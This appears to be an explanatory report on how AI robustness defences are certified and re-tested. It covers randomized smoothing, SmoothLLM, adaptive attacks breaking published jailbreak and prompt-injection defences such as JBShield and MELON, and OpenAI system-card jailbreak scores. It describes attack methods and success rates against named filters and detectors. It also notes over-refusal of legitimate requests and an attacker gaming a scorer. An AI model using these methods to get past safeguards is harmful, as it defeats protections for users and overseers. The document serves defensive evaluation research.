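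The 64.0% at radius 0.5 may not be the record, because an older method called DensePure reached 64.6% in Lei and colleagues' own comparison. DensePure uses a *diffusion model*, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classifying each copy. Lei and colleagues paired it with a classifier that gets 81% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right, while *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one that gets 88.6% right. A stronger classifier would probably raise the certified figure too. The gap between 64.0% and 64.6% is well within the margin of error, which is about four points either way because both figures come from 500 pictures.

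Researchers test on so few pictures because certification is slow. Lei and colleagues' best network needs 100,000 samples and 101 seconds per picture. DensePure needs 52 minutes, even with 10,000 samples. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds per picture, and Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures at that speed would take over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor.

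Two recent methods reduce this computation, but each gives a weaker basis for the certificate. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote in one pass, then subtract a safety margin calibrated on a separate set of pictures. Their guarantee assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as the calibration set, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds up to 494 times higher on small devices. Its method treats the network as roughly linear near the picture and samples from a distribution fitted to that approximation. The confidence bound allows for the limited number of samples, but not for any difference between the fitted distribution and the network's real votes.

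Another approach limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes, without adding noise. Dividing the gap between the top two class scores by that limit gives a radius within which no attack can change the prediction, with no statistical error. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes such networks with one to two billion parameters, while most earlier ones had at most 32 million. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, the larger networks' certified accuracy was up to eight percentage points higher than that of earlier ones.

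### Which attacks the certificate covers

A change of length 1.0 is small. Cohen and colleagues calculate that it could alter one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, it alters each value by about two thirds of a step. A change of length 1.0 is still about eight times as long as the changes in Rusak and colleagues' attack.

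Many attacks fall outside the certified radius. In the RobustBench ranking, the attacker can change every value by up to 4 steps, which can add up to a length of about 6.1, more than any certificate in the table covers. RobustBench's own scores at that size are based on searches that failed to find an attack, which doesn't prove that none exists. A slight rotation or a printed sticker can change pixel values by far more than any certified radius, even though a person would still recognise the picture.

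Researchers sometimes certify against one kind of change and then attack with another. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies a detector against changes of limited total length, but tests it with attacks that limit the change to each feature separately. In every test, the detector's accuracy under these attacks was higher than its certified accuracy, by up to 30 points. The paper calls this a consistency check and acknowledges that it does not prove the certificate covers all such attacks.

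### Whether certificates make a system secure

Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that people are likely to mistake these results for general protection. Their central point is that a certificate doesn't show whether the answer is correct. A picture that an attacker has already pushed well into the wrong class can receive a certificate for the wrong answer. They also imagine a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same class 75% of the vote. It would be useless, but every picture would receive a certificate with a radius of 0.34 at σ = 0.5.

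This objection doesn't undermine the published accuracy figures, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. If 64% of test pictures are certified at radius 0.5, an attacker who starts from those test pictures and stays within 0.5 can't push accuracy below 64%, apart from a small statistical error. The objection matters when the classifier is in use, because the operator sees the radius but doesn't know the right answer or whether someone has already altered the picture.

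Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing where not to search, so developers should reveal them only to trusted users. They also point out that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because many other genuine examples might lie within that distance in one dataset and none in another.

Cullen and colleagues answer two possible replies. They agree with the first, that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent and draw effort away from other defences. They answer the second, that certificates are still a research tool for specialists who understand the limits, by saying that managers and customers will eventually read the claims too. Both answers concern how people present certificates and do not dispute the mathematics.

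The argument for certificates is that a correct proof holds against every attack within its radius, including those nobody has invented yet. Hu and colleagues note that a defence that has only survived testing may later be broken by a better attack, as many have been.

### SmoothLLM and certificates for text

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) adapted smoothing to jailbreaks. They began with attacks that add a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request, and found that the strings are fragile. Randomly replacing 10% of a string's characters cut the success rate of GCG, an automated attack of this type, to below 1%.

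SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, replaces some characters at random in each copy and runs the language model on all of them. A judge decides which answers are jailbreaks, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority. If each copy defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies do so is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

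where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the defence works 99.99% of the time if α is 0.9, and 83% of the time if α is 0.6.

The guarantee depends on how α is calculated. Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. They then calculate α by counting how often random replacements fall on at least k of those characters. Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about the classifier and cover every change within the radius. The proof by Robey and colleagues covers only k-unstable attacks, and an attacker can look for one that isn't k-unstable.

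The test results fit this weakness. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna, an open language model, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. Against PAIR, which rewrites the request in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4. Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive version of GCG that did no better than the original, but this version still relied on an added string. The defence can also make answers less accurate for ordinary users. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on one set of common-sense questions fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

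Later work has tried to defend against attacks that survive spelling changes. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewrites that keep the meaning instead of random character changes, and reports a better balance between safety and usefulness than earlier defences in tests on three attacks. These tests do not prove that the defence works against other attacks.

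In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the k-unstable assumption and concluded that it "rarely holds in practice". As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell quickly at first but didn't reach zero. The curves they fitted for Llama 2 level off at about 1% or 4%, depending on how the defence changes the text. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes, and estimate ε from measured attacks. In their example, an organisation that wants to stop 95% of GCG-style attacks on Llama 2 accepts an ε of 5%, which leads to k = 6 and about ten copies.

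The new assumption is more realistic, but ε is an average over attacks that someone has already run. The 95% is a forecast for similar attacks, and it can be wrong if an attacker searches for strings that survive more changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models, and that they tested only models with seven billion parameters.

Text also lacks an equivalent of the small change to a photograph. An image certificate starts from a picture with a known label and covers every picture close to it. A text certificate can measure closeness by counting inserted, deleted or replaced characters, and Cullen and colleagues mention certificates of this kind for sequence classifiers. But a jailbreak doesn't have to be a small edit of an existing prompt, because an attacker can make the same request in almost entirely different words.

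## Published defences re-tested by adaptive attackers

Since there is no comparable certificate against jailbreaks, developers of language-model defences mostly offer failed attacks as evidence. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack was poorly suited to it. Researchers who re-test published defences with attacks designed for each one usually report far higher attack success rates than the original papers did. Such re-testing began with image classifiers.

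### Image defences that hid the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the classifier's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. A defence can stop this search by making the gradient useless, for instance by rounding pixel values or adding randomness. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but this search no longer finds them.

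In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network, but none had a proof. Seven relied on making the network's gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the missing gradients and broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits on the attacker set in each paper.

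One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack cut this to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, so the encoding had made the classifier easier to attack. In the original tests, an attack prepared on a different network had already lowered accuracy to 67%, further than the attack with full access to the classifier. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the full-access attack must have been poor.

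Athalye and colleagues concluded that developers should finish a defence and then attack it with full knowledge of how it works. If they change the defence afterwards, they need a new attack. A tester who tries several attacks should also count the most damaging one for each picture, instead of reporting only the attack that does the most damage on average. This takes the minimum for each picture before averaging, as in the definition of worst-case accuracy.

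Almost no defence papers included adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose 13 recent defences that illustrated different ideas and lowered the accuracy of every one below what its developers had claimed. Most added no robustness. The developers of 12 of the 13 checked and confirmed the results.

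Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without redesigning it for the new one. Others used attacks with the wrong objective. One defence used a set of detectors to reject altered pictures, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive because its authors "seemed to have done everything right". But the original attack was partly directed at fooling detectors that did not matter. A better-aimed attack reduced accuracy from 30% to 11% for one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% for another.

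Tramèr and colleagues argued that old attacks, including adaptive ones, are only a sanity check, because for any given attack someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. They also argued that people must design adaptive attacks by hand, and that no automated tool can replace this work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly challenges the second claim with a tool that assembles an attack for each defence. In tests on 24 defences, the tool found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack for ten of them, and did about as well or better on the rest. AutoAttack is itself automated, so this result does not show that the tool matches an expert.

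Adversarial training was one of the two ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and its claims held up under re-testing. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing are still the main defences that withstand adaptive attacks. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other threat models.

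### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied the same approach to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They sorted the defences into four groups:

- Prompting defences add text to the model's input. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage optimised to make the model refuse harmful requests.
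- Training defences teach the model to resist examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign are meant to stop prompt injection.
- Filters are separate models that look for attacks in the text. The four tested were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads suspect text, and treats a failure as a sign of hidden instructions. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with a harmless substitute request, and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

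Developers usually test their defences on a fixed list of known attacks, or with a general-purpose automated attack that is given little computing power. AgentDojo, a common test for prompt injection, simulates a workplace where an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings. Some of the material the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries them out. AgentDojo's standard attack uses one fixed template. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, reported that attacks in AgentDojo succeeded against it only 2% of the time.

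Nasr and colleagues chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to beat each defence. All the attacks work as a loop in which the attacker proposes a text, scores the system's response, keeps the best attempts and revises them. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model that makes five tries per session and learns from the scores. In the search version, which is modelled on evolution, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising attempts and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack only against RPO, because such attacks are still unreliable on text. People carried out the fourth kind of attack.

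The table gives the success rates for the seven defences added to ordinary models in AgentDojo. The search was allowed up to 800 queries for each of 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
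| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The other five defences did no better. The search succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a task other than the user's. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

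The abstract gives a success rate "above 90% for most" of the defences, but the rate depends on the underlying model, and no search against GPT-5 Mini exceeded 81%. Nasr and colleagues say prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro better than those for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Results vary a lot between runs, so some of that drop may be chance. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

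PIGuard held up best against the search on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% with no defence to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues left out one promising type of defence. Systems such as CaMeL have the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions cannot add new steps. Most of the attacks they used would have been certain to fail against such systems. According to Nasr and colleagues, these systems suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. Still, the failure of all 12 tested defences is little evidence about whether these systems would fail too.

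### The human contest

Contestants beat all 40 challenges in an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge paired an AgentDojo scenario with one of ten models, sometimes protected by one of five defences. Contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defence was running.

The success rate per submission was often low. Against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that reasons before answering, 11.1% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 0.4% with MELON. MELON therefore stopped most of the attacks that people sent. But if each submission independently had a 0.4% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 500 submissions would be 87%.

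For some models, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 28.8% to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Spotlighting probably didn't help the attackers, though. Nasr and colleagues warn that beginners and people who resubmit the same text many times can distort these averages, so the contest is better evidence of whether a successful attack exists than of how often attacks succeed.

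In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

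### Why the original tests missed these failures

The attacks on a fixed list predate the defence under test, and the defence's developers have often seen them or trained on similar ones. RPO's developers, for example, optimised its protective text against existing attacks. A low score may therefore mean only that the defence has learned to recognise those attacks. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

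The fixed attack in AgentDojo was too weak to show any improvement in GPT-5 Mini because it never worked on that model, even with no defence. Every defence added to the model therefore scored a perfect 0%. Spotlighting's score of 1% on MetaSecAlign's model is also due in large part to the model, which scored 5% without Spotlighting. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate by only two percentage points. Readers therefore need both the defended and undefended scores to judge a defence.

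Other original tests did search for new attacks, but not well enough. The usual choice is GCG, which optimises a string of about 20 word fragments over 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step. Researchers tend to run it without adjusting it to the defence. Data Sentinel's developers reported that their defence missed almost no attacks from GCG or from some simple adaptive methods. When Nasr and colleagues attacked it with reinforcement learning, the first attempts all failed. Partway through training, the attacker found a few texts that had some success and quickly improved them. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped before then and reported that the defence held.

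Nasr and colleagues conclude that an empirical test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", which is worth something only if the testers tried hard to break it.

### JBShield and its replacement

Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three of these re-tests, but other researchers have obtained similar results. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) re-tested JBShield, a defence that reads a language model's internal signals. It gives each prompt one score for harmful content and another for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both are high. A second stage then adjusts the model's internal signals to steer it towards a safe answer. JBShield's developers had run an adaptive test with a modified version of GCG and reported an attack success rate of 0% on the open model Llama 3 8B. They did not describe the modified attack in detail, and Derya and Sunar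 could find no public code for it.

Derya and Sunar's first attack, designed to weaken the model's tendency to refuse, also did badly. The detector caught nearly all the prompts, and at most 6.1% succeeded. An attack aimed only at the detector reached 50%, although many of the prompts that got past it produced nothing harmful. An attack with both aims reached 53.4%. It kept one of JBShield's two scores low, which was enough to prevent an alarm. All three attacks were adaptive, so describing an attack as adaptive in a report does not show that it was a good one.

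These percentages count only the requests for which the search produced a candidate prompt. In the best run, it produced one for 88 of 100 requests, and the attack succeeded on 47, or 53.4% of the 88. With JBShield's second stage switched on, the attack succeeded on 27, or 30.7%. Without the second stage, recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples gave success rates between 43.6% and 64.1%.

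Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification, or RTV. It compares the signals a prompt produces at several layers of the model with those produced by ordinary harmless and harmful prompts, and flags anything that resembles neither. When set to falsely flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught all 164 prompts they had designed to beat JBShield. Those prompts had not been designed against RTV, so Derya and Sunar created two new attacks with full knowledge of how it worked. The more successful one succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

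This is a much better test than most defences get from their own developers, but 7% is not RTV's worst case. Derya and Sunar stopped each search after 600 steps, and most searches came close to that limit. Successful searches tended to finish early, so more steps might add little, but a different attack might succeed more often. Existing attacks already evade RTV more often. It caught only 58% of prompts from the ordinary-language attack PAIR, while JBShield caught 77%. The model may still have refused some of the prompts RTV missed. Derya and Sunar report these weaknesses and say they tested only one model.

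### Whether the attackers were realistic

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. This follows a long-standing security principle that a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues also reject limits on an attacker's computing power. They argue that one defence is no more robust than another just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

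Real attackers may have less information than these researchers had. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, their search had access to each filter's confidence score, which a company can hide from outsiders. Derya and Sunar's attack requires the model's internal parameters, which anyone can download for Llama 3 but only the developers have for Gemini or GPT-5. Their result is therefore strong evidence about JBShield on an open model and weaker evidence about a similar detector behind a commercial service.

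The other defences were not much safer when attackers lacked information about them. The search succeeded against MELON on a Llama model 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time with it. Contestants beat every challenge without knowing which defence, if any, they faced.

A defence can also be worth having if it only makes attacks take more effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attackers and are a useful part of a larger system. But most of the defences they tested added little effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed searches, so they somewhat understate the effort required, but an automated attacker can easily make a few dozen queries. RTV's thirteenfold increase in effort is more substantial, and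 experts have spent months attacking some classifier safeguards.

A developer can therefore reasonably make claims about how much effort an attack takes, provided that the developer measures it. Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure, in the sense that encryption is, if it can be broken with a fixed amount of ordinary computing, such as a day on a cluster of graphics processors. Such a defence may still be adequate against someone who won't spend a day on it, but a reader can judge that only if the report gives the effort required by the best known attack along with its success rate.

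### Why language models are harder to test than image classifiers

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that adversarial robustness, still unsolved for images, is an even harder problem for language models. With images, the attacker usually works within a precise limit and succeeds by causing a wrong label. A jailbreak can be any text, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user supplied, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing.

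The worst input is also harder to find for language models than for image models. An image attacker can change pixel values smoothly and follow the gradient, and for images this method consistently beats people. Text can only change by a word or fragment at a time, and skilled people still find attacks that automated searches miss. The results of Nasr and colleagues support this. A developer can run a strong standard attack on a vision model in an afternoon, but a similar test of a language model may require a contest with hundreds of people. Companies have also begun to run adaptive searches on their own models, as Google has with Gemini.

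Scoring is also less reliable, because researchers often use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack that fools the defence may fool the judge too. Rando and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a developer uses the same judge inside the defence to block harmful answers. The defence would get a perfect score no matter how many harmful answers the judge missed. Outsiders also cannot always repeat a test on the same commercial model, because companies update their models without notice.

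These objections apply less to prompt injection. An agent either sends the attacker's email or it doesn't, and AgentDojo can usually check this automatically, although human judges had to settle contestants' appeals against some of its decisions. Most of Nasr and colleagues' results are of this kind. Their jailbreak results depend more on judgement, so they checked every successful attack by hand. In one case, their automated attacker had earned high scores by repeating a string many times, which exploited the scoring method rather than any weakness in the defence.

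Rando and colleagues also consider reasons for optimism. Preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than classifying every image correctly, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Several imperfect safeguards together may also make failures rare enough. They agree that such layers have protected users, but warn that systems that are complicated and kept secret are hard for outsiders to test, so serious weaknesses may go unnoticed.

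Newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be real progress in the average case, but say that worst-case security has "barely improved", since most models still give harmful answers under a determined attack. They suggest that researchers who want to measure progress should work on narrower problems with exact rules, like the pixel limit used for images. For jailbreaks, such a rule might allow the attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length. Failing this test would show that a defence is insecure, but passing it would not show that the defence is secure against real attackers, who can write whatever they like.

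## Jailbreak scores in system cards

System cards usually report resistance to jailbreaks as the share of a fixed set of attacks that the model withstood. OpenAI has published such scores for successive models and has changed the set as it became too easy for them. Readers can take three claims from a score. The weakest is that the new model did better than the last one on this set of attacks. A stronger claim is that jailbreaking the model takes a lot of time or skill. The strongest is that the model is safe against determined attackers, who keep changing their approach until something works. A fixed-set score supports only the weakest claim. The other two need evidence from people or programs that attacked the new model itself.

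### How OpenAI produced its StrongREJECT scores

OpenAI tested the models in its GPT-5 series on StrongREJECT, an academic jailbreak benchmark. The tester applies known jailbreak techniques to a list of harmful requests, sends the resulting prompts to the model and passes the answers to an automatic grader. OpenAI uses a measure called *not_unsafe*, the share of answers that do not break its content policies. If a tester combines each of 100 requests with ten jailbreaks and the grader flags ten of the 1,000 answers, the score is 99%.

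These attacks are static, and developers can train their models to resist them, so scores drift towards 100%. By the time of GPT-5.2, OpenAI described the set as "highly saturated" and removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, consistently handled safely. Removing such examples can lower a model's score even if the model hasn't changed. If the tester in the example drops 900 prompts that every model passes, the same ten failures are now among 100 prompts, and the score falls from 99% to 90%.

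The filtered set was still useful for detecting when a new model had got worse, which is what fixed sets do best. GPT-5.2's "thinking" version scored higher than GPT-5.1's, but its faster "instant" version scored lower than its predecessor. OpenAI investigated and found that grader errors explained part of the drop. The rest seemed to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help.

### The scores for GPT-6 Astra

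For its next generation, OpenAI used a harder set, which the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. It is a fixed collection of prompts written by other AI models, including GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI trained earlier in the year. OpenAI instructed these attackers to jailbreak "past GPT models". The card's table gives the percentage of attacks that each model refused. OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card later in September.

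| Attacks | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cyber | 57.0 | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

For the tests in the table, OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other safeguards that screen conversations in its products, so the refusal rates describe the model alone. Under these conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks. OpenAI sold the model to the public with safeguards that the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) called "our most robust yet". FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the model with safeguards on and reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that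 it had found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. The refusal rates therefore don't predict how often users of OpenAI's products get harmful help.

Scores from different cards are even harder to compare. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that readers should generally not compare its latest safety scores with those from older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. One model name can also cover several versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for an August update, distinguishes between July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol that were in use at the same time in different products. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it first launched.

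### Refusing 91.5% of cyber attacks

OpenAI first published the cyber result on September 1, two days before the card, in a blog post titled *Path to Astra* (2026). The post explains why OpenAI considered Astra safe to release even though the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help. One reason it gives is that on "our set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests", compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not explain how OpenAI made the set. A reader could easily conclude that Astra refuses more than nine in ten people who try to misuse it for hacking.

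In the system card, OpenAI calls the test an evaluation of "known jailbreaks" and says the low scores of the two older models are expected, because the prompts were "designed to jailbreak earlier models". It adds that "this section only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". None of these qualifications appears beside the figure in the blog post.

Astra scored 91.5% (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59% (53.9% to 64.1%). The width of the intervals implies a set of roughly 350 prompts. The gap between the scores is far too large to be chance, so Astra is clearly the better model on these prompts.

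The size of the improvement is less certain because the attackers worked against earlier models. OpenAI does not mention adding attacks developed against Astra to the set. The defended KataGo also looked unbeatable until researchers resumed training its old attacker, and nobody can tell from the 91.5% whether Astra would do better against renewed attacks.

Astra may also have learned patterns in some of the attacks, because half of the prompts came from attackers that had generated training data for it. OpenAI sensibly took the other half from an attacker it had kept out of training, but the card gives one score for both halves. If all of Astra's failures were in the held-out half, its refusal rate there would be 83%, which would still be a good result. OpenAI could show how Astra did on each half by publishing separate scores.

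Even on old attacks, the bare model failed 8.5% of the time, or on about 30 prompts, and an attacker needs only one that works. The score shows a big improvement on this set, but it does not show that Astra is hard to jailbreak, let alone that it would withstand new attacks designed for it.

### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues supply a more exact way to put this. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, in the same way that a poll estimates the views of a population. In Chouldechova and colleagues' framework, a tester has to specify three things before the probability means anything:

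- the criterion for success, meaning which answers really count as harmful
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests the attacker might make and how often
- the conditions, including what the attacker knows, which methods it uses and how many tries it gets

Astra's score of 91.5% corresponds to an attack success rate of 8.5%. This rate estimates the probability that the bare model gives what OpenAI's grader would judge to be unsafe help, given a random prompt from the same attackers on the same kinds of cyber request.

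Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing success rates. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. They imagine a medical trial that compares survival after three years of standard care with survival after two years of a new treatment. Even a statistically significant difference would not show that the new treatment was better, and enrolling more patients would not help.

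OpenAI's comparison passes this test if the claim is only about the prompt set, since all the models faced the same prompts. It is harder to defend if the claim is about robustness in general. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed on the target itself, from transfer attacks, developed on another system and then tried on the target. All the attacks on Astra were transfer attacks, while the older models faced prompts designed to beat models of their own generation. A fairer comparison would have the same attackers develop new attacks on each model with the same budget.

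The second requirement, *measurement validity*, is that the reported rates must measure those probabilities accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with an unusual way of giving safe answers. Two different automatic judges often marked these answers as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Claude 2.1 would therefore look less safe than it was. If the true success probability is α, the rate that a judge reports will on average be

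reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks as harmful.

The formula shows why grading errors matter more as models improve. If OpenAI's grader caught every harmful answer but wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones, GPT-5.6 Sol's true failure rate would be 39% instead of 41%, a small difference. Astra's would be 5.7% instead of 8.5%, so a third of its apparent failures would be grading mistakes. A grader that missed harmful answers would make Astra look safer than it is. OpenAI found grader errors in the GPT-5.2 results, but the Astra card gives no error rates for the grader on these attacks.

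A model can also score well by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna refused more of the cyber attacks than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Over-refusal explains little of Astra's improvement. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That increase inconveniences users, but it is tiny compared with the rise in refused attacks from 5.8% to 97.3%.

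### Attacks on Astra itself

The Astra card also describes tests with adaptive attackers. In one, automated attackers conversed with the bare model and changed their strategy in response to its answers. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as "quite different" from those it trained against. For a budget of n attempts, Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. This is stronger evidence than the static score that Astra is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, because the attackers could adapt to both models.

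OpenAI calls this measure the "worst-case defender success rate". It is based on the worst outcome in n attempts by particular programs, so the term is too strong if readers take it to cover every attacker.

OpenAI's most demanding test searched for new jailbreaks against Astra with all its safeguards in place. The automated attackers could see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal policies, which outsiders cannot read. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours on processors equivalent to Nvidia's A100, counting only computation by the model under attack.

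OpenAI used ExploitBench to judge whether a cyber jailbreak was useful to an attacker. In this benchmark, a model must turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Astra scores 100% when the safeguards don't interfere. Neither previously reported jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced qualifying exploits. The search for new techniques did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and says it is still testing those protections.

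So a determined attacker with inside information did succeed against Astra's safeguards before release. OpenAI does not report how many jailbreaks the search found or how much computation each one took. The 200,000 hours show that OpenAI tried hard, but not how much effort a successful attack would take, which readers would need to know to judge how hard Astra is to jailbreak. They also do not show how the repaired safeguards would fare in another search of the same size.

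Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so they knew more than an ordinary user would. They looked for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden help without making the model noticeably less capable. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own search, with more access, had found something. The organisations' result supports the claim that Astra is hard to jailbreak, but how strongly depends on how hard they tried, and OpenAI does not name them or say how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made.

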